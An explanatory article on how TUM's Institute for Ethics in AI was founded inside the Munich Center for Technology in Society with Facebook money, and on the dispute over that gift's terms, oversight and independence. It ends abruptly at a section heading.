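# The Munich Center for Technology in Society and TUM's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence

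## How the AI ethics institute was founded inside the Munich Center for Technology in Society

The Technical University of Munich (TUM), a public university in Bavaria, founded the Munich Center for Technology in Society (MCTS) in 2012 as a research center for the social study of science and technology. In 2019 TUM founded the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI), for which Facebook pledged $7.5 million (about €6.5 million). Critics questioned whether a technology company should fund research on the ethics of its own field, and the institute is known outside Munich mainly for that dispute.

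TUM founded the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence inside the MCTS in 2019. It announced the institute that way three times that year, and the Bavarian science ministry told the state parliament the same thing. Published accounts often wrongly treat the two as separate bodies in this period, with publicly funded social scientists at the MCTS and Facebook-funded ethicists at the institute. The formal tie ended only in 2021, when TUM reorganised itself and the MCTS ceased to exist as a center.

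### The center

TUM set up the MCTS with money from the Excellence Initiative, a competition in which Germany's federal and state governments gave extra funds to selected universities. The center's founding director was Klaus Mainzer, a philosopher of science who had held a chair at TUM since 2008, according to his CV (BayFOR, *Prof. Dr. Klaus Mainzer*). Ethicists worked there almost from the start. When TUM (2013) announced research on the risks of large technical projects, with Mainzer as the contact, the team included ethicists and philosophers as well as engineers and economists. Sabine Maasen, a sociologist of science, came from the University of Basel in 2013 and took over the center in 2014, according to her CV (European Forum Alpbach, *Sabine Maasen*). She was still its director when the IEAI opened.

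The center's field was science and technology studies (STS), the study of how people make science and technology and how these and society shape each other. TUM's *The STS Department*, by the successors of the MCTS, reduces this to two questions for every topic, from water management to self-driving vehicles: what good or bad consequences could new knowledge or technology have, and what social conditions, such as political conflicts or cultural habits, shape how it comes about? The second question is the more distinctive. While an ethicist might ask how a self-driving car should behave in a collision, an STS researcher would also use interviews, observation or documents to find out who decided that such cars were worth building.

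By 2018 the MCTS had a high position in TUM's structure. The *Charter of the Technical University of Munich* (2018), which was in force when the IEAI was founded, lists it as one of six Integrative Research Centers. These centers do research and teaching across departments, and the Charter classes them as Central Institutions, separate from the departments and schools. The MCTS could also award doctorates, a right that German universities normally reserve for their faculties. Wihoforschung, a German portal for research on higher education, lists four doctoral titles the center conferred and a master's programme in STS. In its application for the next round of excellence funding, TUM (2018) counted the MCTS among 28 academic units, alongside 15 departments.

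In January 2019, a member of the Bavarian parliament asked about the new institute. According to the parliament's printed record, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 23. Januar 2019* (Bayerischer Landtag, 2019), the MCTS then had 58 research staff, four professorships, two junior group leaders and 13 administrators, or 77 people if every post was filled. The IEAI had a director, and the ministry said that TUM planned to add research staff and a managing director but was still working out the details.

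### From the announcement to the opening

Facebook announced its support on 20 January 2019. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, confirmed the funding to TUM professors Thomas Hofmann and Christoph Lütge at the Digital-Life-Design conference in Munich. Hofmann was then a vice president of the university, and Lütge was to run the institute. Lütge has degrees in business informatics and philosophy and had held TUM's chair of business ethics since 2010.

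TUM and Facebook described the new institute differently. In *New Research Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, TUM wrote that it had founded the IEAI under Lütge "within the MCTS". It presented the gift as a way to speed up an existing strategy, and named the founding of the MCTS seven years earlier, in 2012, as a result of the same commitment.

In *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela (2019), Facebook's director of applied machine learning, gave the company's account. He repeatedly used the word "independent" to describe the institute, its research and the academic contributions he hoped it would make. He named Lütge, briefly described the advisory board and praised TUM's work on the social implications of AI, but did not mention the MCTS, where much of that work went on. The press relied largely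 on Facebook's post. DW's *Facebook funds AI ethics center in Munich* (2019) reported that the company would help create "an independent ethics research center", a description that gave little indication that the center would be part of the MCTS.

Nothing in Facebook's post contradicts TUM, though. A donor announcing a gift has little reason to explain how the recipient is organised, and the post's title calls the institute a "TUM Institute". TUM seems to have seen no conflict, since its own release quotes Quiñonero Candela's phrase "independent TUM Institute" a few lines below the statement that the institute is part of the MCTS.

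The most detailed statement came a few days later. Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked the state government what the institute's research brief was, how TUM would staff it and how TUM would protect its scientific independence from Facebook. The science ministry replied, according to the Bayerischer Landtag's record of 24 January, that TUM was founding the institute within the MCTS and embedding it in the center's work. It also said that the institute's main research areas would be coordinated within the MCTS, which TUM's release had not mentioned. The reply is good evidence but not fully independent. Several of its sentences match TUM's press release nearly word for word, so the ministry was probably passing on what the university had told it. Still, the ministry was answering a formal question in parliament, where a wrong answer would have had consequences.

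The institute opened later than planned. Research Professional News had reported that it would open in February. In June, TUM's president, Wolfgang Herrmann, appointed an advisory board of six outside experts, and the institute invited researchers to propose projects. IEAI's announcement of the board, *TUM convenes advisory board of the Institute for Ethics in AI*, describes the institute as "integrated in" the MCTS. The institute opened on 7 October 2019. Hofmann, by then president, hosted the event, and Dorothee Bär, the federal government's commissioner for digital affairs, was the guest of honour. TUM (2019) wrote that day that the IEAI would work "as part of the MCTS". Maasen spoke at the event as director of the MCTS, and IEAI still shows the video.

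Maasen and Lütge also both held endowed chairs, professorships that a private donor pays for, in Germany usually for a fixed number of years before the university takes over the cost. Hers was the Friedrich Schiedel Endowed Chair of Sociology of Science, and his was the Peter Löscher Endowed Chair of Business Ethics. Private money had therefore helped to pay for the professors at the head of both the MCTS and the institute. This doesn't make the MCTS a privately funded center, but it does make the contrast between a public body and a private one less clear.

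### A unit of a center, and independence of a donor

A German university institute is almost never independent in the ordinary sense of standing on its own. The university is the legal person that employs the staff, signs the contracts and accepts the gifts, and an institute is a way of organising some of its people. Under the charter, the university's Board of Management may adopt rules for a scientific institution's organisation and responsibilities, in agreement with those who run it. The centers also answer to a higher authority within the university. The *TUM IAS Statute* places TUM-IAS, a sister center of the MCTS, under the responsibility of the Board of Management, and the MCTS held the same rank in the charter.

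The IEAI was one level below the MCTS. When TUM (2020) republished its charter in September 2020, almost a year after the IEAI opened, the list of Integrative Research Centers had grown to seven and included the MCTS but not the IEAI. A unit in that position depends on a larger one for some things, such as the right to award a doctorate, and can expect the larger one to have a say in its research plans.

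An institute's place in the university's hierarchy does not determine whether it is independent of a donor. That depends on whether the donor can choose the topics, pick the people or hold back the results. The ministry told Osgyan in a single answer that the IEAI belonged to the MCTS and that it was fully independent of Facebook in research and teaching, and the two claims are compatible. The institute's place in the MCTS is easy to check, but its independence depends on the terms of the gift and on how people behaved afterwards.

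How firmly the MCTS controlled the institute is less clear. Herrmann, as president of the university, appointed the advisory board, rather than Maasen as head of the center. A committee of three professors decides on research projects. According to IEAI's *Governance*, its members are Lütge, Maasen and Eugenia Conceição-Heldt, a scholar of European and global governance. The director of the MCTS was therefore one of three people deciding what the institute would study, which is more influence than many parent bodies have but well short of control. The ministry's word for the relationship, "coordinated", is probably about right.

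### The reform of 2021

TUM then replaced its faculties, the structure in which this arrangement made sense, with a smaller number of schools. TUM's *Organizational Structure* describes the reform as the most extensive in the university's history. The board of trustees voted on the charter amendment on 24 March 2021, the ministry approved it on 11 May, and Hofmann signed it on 17 May. The amended charter (TUM, 2021) no longer lists the MCTS among the research centers. Its list of schools includes a new School of Social Sciences and Technology (SOT), which has three department heads on its executive board.

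TUM launched the school on 14 October 2021, merging the faculties of governance and educational sciences with the MCTS (TUM, 2021). It had 39 chairs and professorships and about 2,200 students. The founding dean, Urs Gasser, had come that year from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society.

Inside the school, the MCTS became the Department of Science, Technology and Society (STS Department), and most of its people stayed. TUM's *About the STS Department* calls the department the new academic home of more than 70 researchers from the MCTS. TUM's *PhD Position in STS* (2021), a job advertisement from the week after the launch, gives a figure of about 60. The two figures may count different groups, but both are close to the 64 researchers and professors the ministry counted in January 2019. There is also continuity in the leadership. Jörg Niewöhner heads the department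 in 2026, according to TUM's *Contact*, and his deputy is Sebastian Pfotenhauer, whom TUM's *Prof. Dr. Sebastian Pfotenhauer* describes as co-director of the MCTS.

The IEAI became a unit of the school rather than part of the STS Department, where one would expect to find a former unit of the MCTS. TUM's announcement of 14 October deals with the MCTS but does not mention the institute, so the end of the formal tie has to be dated from the end of the center itself. That was in 2021, no earlier than the new charter of May, if one goes by the statutes, and no later than the launch in October. The consolidated charter does not settle the exact date because it leaves the date of effect to a separate amending statute.

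Lütge's contact address was still at mcts.tum.de when TUM (2022) announced a partnership between the IEAI and the Japanese technology company Fujitsu on 21 January 2022. This is only weak evidence that the old arrangement was still in place, since e-mail domains tend to outlast the organisations behind them. The address in the IEAI's *Privacy Policy* is now at sot.tum.de.

In 2026, the IEAI is associated with the same school as the successors of the MCTS but is separate from them. TUM lists three departments in the school (Governance, Educational Sciences, and Science, Technology and Society). The IEAI is not one of them, though the school's name appears at the top of the institute's website. The chair held by Lütge, the institute's director, is listed on the Department of Governance's website, so it is also in a different department from the MCTS's successors. TUM's *Technology and Society*,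 an overview of the university's work in this area, lists the IEAI separately below the school, but it mixes whole schools with small institutes, so this placement is little evidence of the IEAI's rank.

The common description of two separate bodies therefore fits the present much better than the founding, and the institute's own account of itself may have contributed to it. The 2019 announcement of the advisory board described TUM as a driving force in research on science, technology and society, then placed the new institute within the MCTS. IEAI still opens its description of itself with almost the same words about TUM, but now follows them with the year 2019 and TUM's strategy of "Human-Centered Engineering", and doesn't mention the MCTS.

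## The terms of Facebook's gift and the safeguards around it

Facebook pledged $7.5 million (€6.5 million in TUM's figures) over five years. *Warum Facebook ein Institut für Ethik in München finanziert* (Köver, 2019) gives €6.6 million, a slightly different conversion of the same sum. Some accounts give €7.5 million, which confuses the two currencies and overstates the gift by about 15%.

The parties used different words for the money. TUM called it a "financial gift" in January 2019 and a donation by October. Quiñonero Candela, writing for Facebook, called it an "initial funding grant" within a partnership. The Bavarian science ministry called it third-party funding, the German term for money a university raises beyond its basic state budget, and referred to a cooperation agreement in the same reply. The difference matters because a company normally gets something in return under a research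 contract, such as a report or rights to the results, but gets nothing in return for a gift. What Facebook could expect depends on the terms it agreed with TUM.

### The gift letter

The document that set those terms reportedly has the heading "Facebook Unrestricted Gift Letter". Christian Kreiss, a professor at Aalen University of Applied Sciences, wrote about it in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, under a headline that called it a telling secret contract. The terms that follow come from secondary accounts of the letter, not from its own text, and the exact wording could make any of them weaker or stronger:

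1. Facebook makes a first payment of $1.5 million.
2. Facebook may stop all further payments without giving reasons.
3. Christoph Lütge heads the institute.
4. TUM needs Facebook's prior written approval to appoint anyone else as head.

Under these terms, TUM could count on the initial payment of $1.5 million, a fifth of the $7.5 million gift. Facebook could withhold the other $6 million. At the exchange rate TUM used, these amounts are about €1.3 million and €5.2 million. The first payment equals one year's share of a five-year gift, so the letter may simply have set up annual instalments.

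Under the reported terms, Facebook could stop paying without giving reasons, so TUM would have had no grounds to dispute the decision. A university can dispute such a decision if the funder may stop only for cause, such as misuse of the money or a failure to hire anyone. The use of instalments matters less, because a donor has good reason not to hand over five years' money at once to an institute that has a director but no staff.

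The sums were also large relative to the institute's commitments. When it opened in October 2019, TUM said the first research projects had total funding of about €2.3 million, roughly €1 million more than Facebook's first payment. TUM did not say where all of this money came from. Unless a second payment had already arrived or TUM was adding money from elsewhere, the institute had committed within its first year to spending money that Facebook could still withhold.

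### What TUM and the two governments said in public

None of this is apparent from TUM's public statements. In January 2019 TUM wrote that Facebook supported the institute "without further specifications". The October announcement described the donation as "not subject to any conditions or expectations". Lütge said in DWIH New York's *An Interview with Christoph Lütge* that there were "no obligations whatsoever towards Facebook".

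The Bavarian science ministry backed TUM twice. In its January 2019 reply to Verena Osgyan, it ruled out any influence by Facebook. Osgyan followed up in July, asking whether the government knew the contract's contents and wording. She also asked what the government thought of the cooperation at a time when the Federal Office of Justice was in dispute with Facebook over the Network Enforcement Act, a German law on illegal content on social networks.

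The ministry's answer, in the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019* (2019), is hard to defend. The ministry wrote that it did not have the exact text of the contract. But it also wrote that a university may take a company's money only if the company cannot influence the content of the research, that this was assured here, and that Facebook could have no influence of any kind. It cited TUM for the claim that Facebook had made no stipulations, and stated the rest without attribution. It had no concerns about the cooperation and considered the fine that the Federal Office of Justice had imposed on Facebook irrelevant.

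In early 2019, members of the Left Party asked the federal government sixteen questions about the institute. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence an der TU München* (2019), the government replied that it had no information about the institute's aims or the agreement and had taken no part in the talks. It said that private funding does not in itself call the independence of research into question. It also said that the university was responsible for precautions to protect academic freedom, and that under Germany's division of powers it was not the federal government's place to judge them.

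German universities have the legal right to decide for themselves whether to accept outside money, and both governments cited that right. This explains why the ministry had no copy of the contract, but not why it vouched for a contract it had not read. The ministry's two assurances repeat TUM's own statement and add almost nothing as independent confirmation.

### Whether an unrestricted gift can come with these terms

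Lütge's description of the agreement is largely compatible with the reported clauses. In Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019), he said that there were "clear statements" on paper that the institute was "entirely free" to spend the money on any research it liked. That fits the letter's heading, because a gift is unrestricted when the donor does not earmark it for a topic or a product. Facebook's right to stop concerns money it has not yet given, so the institute can be free to spend what it receives and still have no claim to further payments.

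Over five years, though, Facebook's freedom to stop paying can affect the institute's independence. Suppose that in its second year the institute found that Facebook's ranking of posts spread hate speech, and published the finding. Under the reported terms, Facebook could not block the paper or ask for its money back, but it could decline to make the next payment. Since it owed no explanation, nobody outside the company could tell whether it was punishing the institute or just cutting costs. The researchers would know this before they chose the topic, and might avoid it. If they did, there would be no rejected manuscript to show that the funding had influenced them.

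This argument about incentives doesn't show that anyone at TUM gave in to them, and some early evidence suggests otherwise. One of the institute's first projects was to model how hate speech and fake news spread on social media, and to study where responsibility for such "firestorms" lies. An institute anxious to avoid offending Facebook would have been unlikely to start with that subject.

Lütge responded to the worry about dependence by telling Times Higher Education that the money would pay for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers on temporary contracts, not new permanent professorships. This, he said, would put the institute under less pressure to win a second grant and make it less tempted to keep Facebook happy. That is a fair point about renewal, since a university that has created permanent chairs with a company's money must find another way to pay their salaries when the money runs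 out. But it doesn't address the reported right to stop payments during the first five years. A doctoral student on a three-year contract depends on the second and third payments. TUM could have removed this problem by promising to cover the contracts itself, but Lütge mentioned no such promise.

The clause about the director is much harder to reconcile with TUM's statements, because requiring the donor's written approval for a new head is a condition. If the secondary accounts are right, the October statement that the gift came without any conditions was wrong, and so was Lütge's statement that there were no obligations of any kind. The ministry's narrower claim, that the institute was free to set its own research priorities, could still be true.

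The clause can be read innocently. Donors often back a person as much as a plan, and a company that gives $7.5 million because it trusts a particular professor may want to be asked before someone else takes over. The clause did not allow Facebook to dismiss Lütge. It also added less to Facebook's power than it might seem, because Facebook could already stop paying at any time if it disliked an appointment. But the clause did require TUM to ask Facebook first, so TUM could not choose a successor on academic grounds and then see how Facebook reacted.

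The head of a small institute has considerable influence over its work. Lütge spoke for the institute in public and, as director, was one of the three people who decided on projects. In the interview with DWIH New York, he said that regulation of digital markets called for caution at that point and that he preferred to start with ethical guidelines. He also thought that Europe's data protection law, suitably revised, could become a blueprint for other regions, so he was not simply an ally of the industry. Still, a company content with a director's general outlook has no need to instruct him, and a veto over his successor protects that outlook better than a clause about research topics would.

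TUM publicly maintained from the start that the money was a gift, that the institute alone decided how to use it, and that outside experts would help keep the research agenda independent. This defence addresses the charge that Facebook could dictate research, but not the right to stop paying or the veto over the director.

### The Advisory Board and the selection committee

Facebook had openly asked for an advisory role. In January 2019 Quiñonero Candela wrote that the company looked forward to offering "an industry perspective on academic research proposals", which would make them "more actionable and impactful". He added that Facebook might share tools and expertise, for instance on algorithmic bias, the tendency of some software to treat groups of people unequally. Commenting on proposals would not give Facebook a right to decide on them, but a donor's comments have most effect at that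 stage, because the researchers have not yet settled their question and still need the money. Asked about the exchange of expertise, Lütge said that the institute's researchers would share opinions with Facebook, "but with others too".

The main public safeguard against such influence was the Advisory Board. Lütge had promised that no Facebook employee would sit on it, and none did. IEAI listed six members:

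| Member | Position in June 2019 |
|---|---|
| Petra Ahrweiler | Professor of the sociology of technology and innovation, University of Mainz |
| Anton Losinger | Auxiliary bishop in Augsburg, responsible for bioethics and social policy |
| Christoph Meinel | Director of the Hasso Plattner Institute for digital engineering, Potsdam |
| Hannes Schwaderer | Head of Intel Germany and president of Initiative D21, an association |
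| Dieter Spath | President of acatech, the German academy of engineering, and head of a Fraunhofer research institute |
| Zuzanna Warso | Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, Warsaw |

The board therefore had no Facebook employees, but one of its six seats went to the chipmaker Intel, which has its own interest in how strictly governments regulate AI. One seat did not give Intel control, and Facebook had announced from the beginning that the board would include industry. The bishop and the human rights advocate on the board were also unlikely to defer to technology companies. But excluding Facebook employees guards against instructions from one company and does little about assumptions that technology companies share.

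It is less clear how much power the board had, because IEAI has described its role in two ways. In the June 2019 release, the board was to play a central part in selecting research projects, assessing and ranking proposals under "strict rules". Each proposal had to come from two applicants, at least one of them at TUM, and combine engineering with social science. According to IEAI's governance page, however, the Research Selection Committee of Lütge, Maasen and Conceição-Heldt decides on projects, while the board evaluates the institute's progress and makes recommendations on its future direction.

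The two descriptions are consistent if the board ranked the proposals and the committee then made the choice, or if the board lost influence after the first round. In either case, the board did not make the final decision, and IEAI does not explain what happens when the committee disagrees with the board.

The advisory board could notice and object if proposals critical of social media companies kept failing. Its members did not depend on the institute for their living, so they could also resign in public, which is probably the strongest sanction an advisory body has. They could not overrule the committee or make Facebook pay, and IEAI gives them no part in choosing the director. TUM's president appointed them, so the board is a check on the donor more than on the university.

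The committee had more power but was less independent of TUM. It could reject projects that Facebook liked and approve projects that Facebook disliked. Maasen and Conceição-Heldt held their own chairs at TUM and could together outvote Lütge if the committee decided by majority, though IEAI does not state a voting rule. This arrangement is a real obstacle to a donor who wants to pick topics. It does much less to prevent caution about displeasing the donor, because the committee could only choose among the proposals it received, and all three members belonged to the university that stood to lose up to $6 million.

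The published list of board members is probably out of date. In May 2026 IEAI still listed the same six people in the same positions as in June 2019, and still wrote that the board "will evaluate" the institute's work. Several of the six led other organisations, and they are unlikely to have all kept their posts for seven years. The page is good evidence of how the institute set up its oversight, but not of who carries it out now.

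### Codes of conduct and other donors

The ministry also relied on TUM's own rules. In January 2019 it told the Bayerischer Landtag that the gift was subject to the TUM Fundraising Code of Conduct, which was binding for all fundraising. In July it also cited the TUM Research Code of Conduct. The institute commits in IEAI's *Statement of Integrity* to following all of the university's codes in its research, communication and operations.

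Such codes can give a researcher under pressure something to cite and a university grounds to refuse a bad offer. But they bind TUM and its staff, not Facebook, so no code could oblige the company to keep paying. The ministry did not quote any provision of the codes in either reply. It also could not have checked the agreement against them, because it did not have the agreement. Only TUM, which was receiving the money, could have done that.

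More donors would have protected the institute better than any of these rules, since a donor's threat to withdraw matters less when the institute can pay its staff from other sources. Facebook and Lütge both said in early 2019 that the institute would look for other donors, and it found some. IEAI now names corporate partners, research agencies, TUM and the Bavarian government as its sources of support. Its list of "past and current" supporters and partners includes Meta (Facebook's company name since 2021), Fujitsu, IBM, the insurer Munich Re and the German research ministry. The list gives no amounts or dates, so it does not show how quickly the institute came to depend less on Facebook, or whether Facebook paid the full $7.5 million.

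## The dispute over Facebook paying for ethics research

Critics attacked Facebook's gift within two days of its announcement, more than eight months before the institute opened. They had no research to judge yet, so their objections were predictions about the money's effects. Some thought Facebook was buying a better reputation, and some thought it was using ethics to delay regulation. Others expected researchers to go easy on the company without being told to. A good reply to one of these objections may not answer the others.

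### Buying a reputation

Chris Köver of Netzpolitik.org, a German news site on digital rights, called the gift a successful marketing measure in *Warum Facebook ein Institut für Ethik in München finanziert*. Köver pointed out that as soon as Sheryl Sandberg announced the partnership, outlets from the television news programme *Tagesschau* to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported Facebook's commitment to ethical AI. Köver argued that €6.6 million was fairly cheap for such an image campaign. In the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Christian Kreiss, who also wrote about the gift letter, accused TUM of becoming an extension of Facebook's marketing arm. Alexander Filipović, a media ethicist at the Munich School of Philosophy, was also concerned but said he trusted the university.

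Facebook needed to repair its reputation. In April 2018 it had admitted to the US Congress that Cambridge Analytica, a British data firm, had access to the data of up to 87 million users.

Lütge spoke of a "win-win situation" and told Times Higher Education that a gain in reputation for Facebook was acceptable if the institute also made algorithms fairer or systems safer. On this view, the donor's motive matters little as long as the research brings such improvements.

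That is true but incomplete, because the two benefits arrive at different times. Facebook got its headlines in January 2019. The institute would need years to produce anything that could make an algorithm fairer, and a company would then have to use it. Lütge himself warned that Facebook could not just hand over the money without acting on the findings. But an unrestricted gift does not oblige the donor to act on them. If Facebook ignored the findings, it would still have had the publicity, and the institute could do little except complain.

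The campaign, if it was one, also went less smoothly than Köver's account suggests. Facebook got favourable reports at the start, but a long argument followed about whether it should have paid at all. By April 2019 the advertising trade magazine *W&V* had run a piece titled "In der Ethikfabrik von Facebook" ("In Facebook's ethics factory"), which IEAI's *Press Resources & Downloads* lists among the institute's coverage. In December, after details of the gift had come out, the Berlin daily taz called the cooperation questionable and put the German word for "gift" in quotation marks.

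### Ethics in place of regulation

"Ethics washing" is the practice of professing or paying for ethics to look responsible or avoid regulation. Virginia Dignum, then at Delft University of Technology, told Times Higher Education that universities had to be "very aware" of it. She had worked with Lütge on guidelines for socially responsible AI, and stressed that she knew too little about the Munich institute to judge it. Raja Chatila, who directed a robotics institute in Paris, called industry money for ethics research legitimate and positive. He did not accuse TUM of anything either, but warned against treating such money as "absolution" for companies' own responsibilities.

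The worry is still serious because ethics washing can work even when the research is honest. Legislators tend to act when they think companies won't restrain themselves. A company that can point to a university institute writing ethical guidelines can argue that legislators should wait for those guidelines before passing a law. Good guidelines would serve this purpose better than poor ones, so showing that Facebook had no influence on the research doesn't answer the charge.

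Facebook's announcement gives the charge some support. Facebook (2019) mentioned the institute alongside voluntary efforts such as Fairness Flow, a tool for measuring bias in AI models, and the Partnership on AI, an association Facebook helped found. The company also expected the institute to offer guidance to legislators.

Lütge conceded that companies sometimes fund academic guidance to avoid regulation, but replied that Facebook had made clear it was happy to accept government oversight. This is a weak reply, since a company can welcome oversight in general and still fight each particular rule. Facebook's dispute with the Federal Office of Justice suggests that the disagreement was about specific laws, though it doesn't prove that the company was insincere.

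Lütge's preference for ethical guidelines before regulation is more relevant to the dispute, because it suits a company that hopes to delay legislation. He told DWIH New York that it should be clear beforehand that a rule would achieve its aims, and that stifled innovation "cannot bring about its ethical potential". Many people who receive no money from Facebook share this view, and nothing suggests that he adopted it to please a donor.

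The European Union adopted its AI Act, a binding law, in 2024, so the crudest version of the charge, that paying for ethics research would prevent binding laws, was wrong. Such funding may still have softened or slowed particular rules, but nobody could establish that from the history of one institute in Munich.

### Influence without instructions

The third charge concerns which questions researchers choose to study. The journalist Oscar Williams (2019) asked in the *New Statesman* whether Facebook's money threatened the institute's independence. Julia Powles, a scholar of technology law at the University of Western Australia, told him that some of the hardest ethical problems in AI lay with Facebook itself, whose business was to target people by watching what they do. She called funding research that helped to insulate this business "smart strategy". An institute could do good work on robots,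 cars and medicine for years without ever examining that business.

A Facebook spokesperson told Williams that the institute would not have to report to the company on its choice of research or on what it published. A TUM spokesperson added that researchers could ignore any advice from Facebook. Both assurances are about instructions from Facebook, so they don't address Powles's worry, which applies even if the company gives none.

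Williams recalled that in 2017 a Google-funded think tank in Washington parted with a team of researchers after a senior member praised the EU's decision to fine Google. The praise had allegedly angered Eric Schmidt, one of Google's leaders. If the allegation is true, this was open punishment, which the press could report. Williams also said that academics quite often tell journalists they would rather not comment on an issue because it concerns a company that funds them.

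Lütge's argument that temporary contracts lower the pressure to seek a second grant holds for the university but not for the researchers. A postdoctoral researcher on a fixed-term contract needs another contract, and the institute's next grant is an obvious way to fund it. A permanent professor can publish an attack on Facebook and keep the job, which is one of the main reasons universities have permanent professors. An institute staffed by temporary researchers also shrinks or closes without new money, so its director has more reason to seek a renewal.

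A better defence than Lütge's is that the institute awarded project grants to people who already had secure posts. An early three-year grant went to the psychologist Anna Baumert for research on online behaviour, according to the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods (*Anna Baumert and Julia Sasse receive grant for interdisciplinary research on ethics*). Jens Grossklags, TUM's professor for cyber trust, was to lead the team with Baumert and Sasse, and he could have lost the project and kept his chair. In another round the institute took on 15 new principal investigators from TUM. The doctoral students who do much of the daily work on such projects have no comparable protection, but they rarely choose the topic alone.

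### The questions in the Bundestag

The Left Party's members in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, asked why a public university was taking this money. Several of their sixteen questions were mostly about broader issues, including whether a company with Facebook's record on data was a suitable partner for ethics research and what the government concluded from universities' need for outside money. They also asked whether TUM could have paid for such an institute from federal funds, and whether it had applied for any.

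The research ministry answered for the government on 27 February 2019. It left the matter to the university and wrote in the Deutscher Bundestag record that the federal states were responsible for adequate basic funding. It added that company money was only an additional source of income and so did not imply that universities needed private donors. The ministry said it had no information on whether federal money had been an option for TUM.

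The government was correct about who is responsible for what, but it avoided the question. A university can have enough money for its ordinary work and still be unable to open a new institute without a donor. The government had also just told the members that it was providing an initial €500 million for its AI strategy in 2019 and the following years. Facebook's €6.5 million equals 1.3% of that. Public money for AI was available in Germany, and the government named the Weizenbaum Institute, which it helped to fund, as a place that already studied such questions. The ministry did not try to find out whether any of this public money could have paid for an ethics institute in Munich.

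The Left Party also asked whether the government would treat a Facebook-backed institute like any other when awarding research money. The ministry said it awarded grants by competition, under the same rules for every applicant. It seems to have kept to this, since the institute now names the ministry among its past and current supporters.

### What studies of industry funding can establish

Researchers have since tried to measure how much academic work technology companies fund. The best-known attempt is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), in which Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared the technology industry's funding of universities with the tobacco industry's earlier funding of health research. They examined the funding of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from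 large technology companies.

The Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, reports in *Zuckerberg and Meta Reach Deep into Academia* that Meta and Mark Zuckerberg's personal philanthropy have together given hundreds of millions of dollars to more than 100 American colleges and universities. The group argues that the money gives Zuckerberg "potential leverage" over them.

Both counts show that the gift to TUM was part of a common practice, but they do not measure how the money affects research. Even if a study found that funded researchers reached friendlier conclusions, the money might not be the cause, since companies may well choose people who already agree with them or who work on topics that cause them no trouble. Separating the two explanations would require following the same researchers before and after they took the money, or comparing them with similar people who applied and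 got nothing.

The difficulty is greater for Munich because there is only one institute and it has had Facebook's money from the beginning, so there is no earlier period to compare it with. An average across hundreds of professors in North America can't show how three professors in Munich chose between proposals. The useful evidence would be the proposals that the selection committee rejected, its reasons, and candid accounts from researchers who considered studying Facebook, whether or not they applied.

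### Who has paid since 2019

Facebook's five-year funding pledge ended in 2024, but the institute continued and was still adding to its press coverage in 2026. IEAI's *Annual Reports* lists four reports, the latest covering 2023 and 2024.

Lütge wrote in *Announcing the release of the IEAI 2020 Annual Report* that the institute had awarded more than €2.7 million for research on AI ethics. In a separate, undated announcement, IEAI reported more than €1.3 million over three years for seven new projects, on subjects including education, legal technology and mining. If the two sums don't overlap, the known grants total about €4 million, slightly more than three yearly instalments the size of Facebook's reported first payment.

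These figures show what the institute promised to researchers, and Facebook may not have supplied all of that money. They make it unlikely that Facebook stopped after the first payment, since TUM would then have had to find some €2.7 million elsewhere for the projects alone, but they don't show whether Facebook paid the full amount. It is also unclear whether Meta gave anything after the five years, because IEAI's published list of supporters doesn't separate past from current ones.

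Five of the nine names on that list are companies, including TÜV SÜD, which tests and certifies technical products. The other four are the federal research ministry, the EU's Horizon Europe research programme, the engineering association IEEE and Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana. The institute no longer looks like the creation of a single donor, and Meta could harm it less by leaving now than Facebook could have in 2020.

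The institute has still not become independent of industry, and some of its newer money may come with closer ties than Facebook's did. Fujitsu entered a research collaboration under which the institute was to develop "concrete solutions for practical difficulties relating to AI", according to a press release that India Education Diary's *Technical University of Munich* reproduces. Lütge argued in the release that companies would be more eager to introduce AI systems if they had a clear idea of who is accountable for them. That may be true, and usefulness is not in itself a reason to worry about an ethics institute. But a sponsor that helps define the practical problem has a more direct part in the research than a donor who gives money for any topic.

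### Research on Facebook's own products

The institute has funded work close to Facebook's business. In IEAI's *Online-Offline Spillovers*, Jürgen Pfeffer and Matthias Uhl ask whether what happens to people on social media changes how they behave elsewhere. They run field experiments that vary what participants experience on social media, then observe the same people in a laboratory. They expect participants who get a lot of attention online to show more polarised political opinions, and they also test whether attention weakens people's commitment to the truth. Platforms like Facebook are built around attention from other users, so their owners would not welcome evidence that it has these effects.

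Baumert's project is harder to classify. It compares interventions by AI with interventions by people when someone breaks a norm online, and examines the ethics of tailoring the AI's response to the individual. The results could be useful to Facebook's critics and to Facebook itself, which has to deal with abusive posts every day. A project's closeness to the donor's business is therefore, by itself, poor evidence of whether it is independent. The same applies to IEAI's *Immersive Realities Ethics Project*, which studies virtual and augmented reality, for which Meta sells headsets. The project has published a brief on how virtual environments could empower marginalised communities.

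The descriptions of these three projects don't mention testing a Meta product. The institute may have published criticism of one elsewhere, and nothing in the descriptions suggests that Facebook blocked or altered any work.

Stefan Feuerriegel's team at LMU, Munich's other large university, worked with colleagues in Milan and Turin to analyse more than 80,000 political advertisements that ran on Facebook and Instagram before a German federal election. MCML's *How the Meta Algorithm Influences Election Advertising* (2024) reports that Meta's algorithms seemed to favour the content of certain parties. The IEAI may have had good reasons to fund other work, since an ethics institute doesn't necessarily have people who can analyse that much advertising data. A study like this paid for with Facebook's money would still be much stronger evidence of independence than the assurances of 2019, because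 Facebook would have had a reason to object to it.

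## What the two bodies research and how, compared through their projects

At the IEAI, ethicists and engineers wrote software that divides risk between a self-driving car and the people around it. At the MCTS, Ruth Müller, a professor of science and technology policy, helped place ethicists and social scientists in a team building a care robot. Both projects joined engineers with people from other fields, as the IEAI required of all its projects, but they differed in emphasis. The driving project turned a moral choice into numbers, while the robot project studied how engineers came to define their problem.

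### Dividing risk among road users

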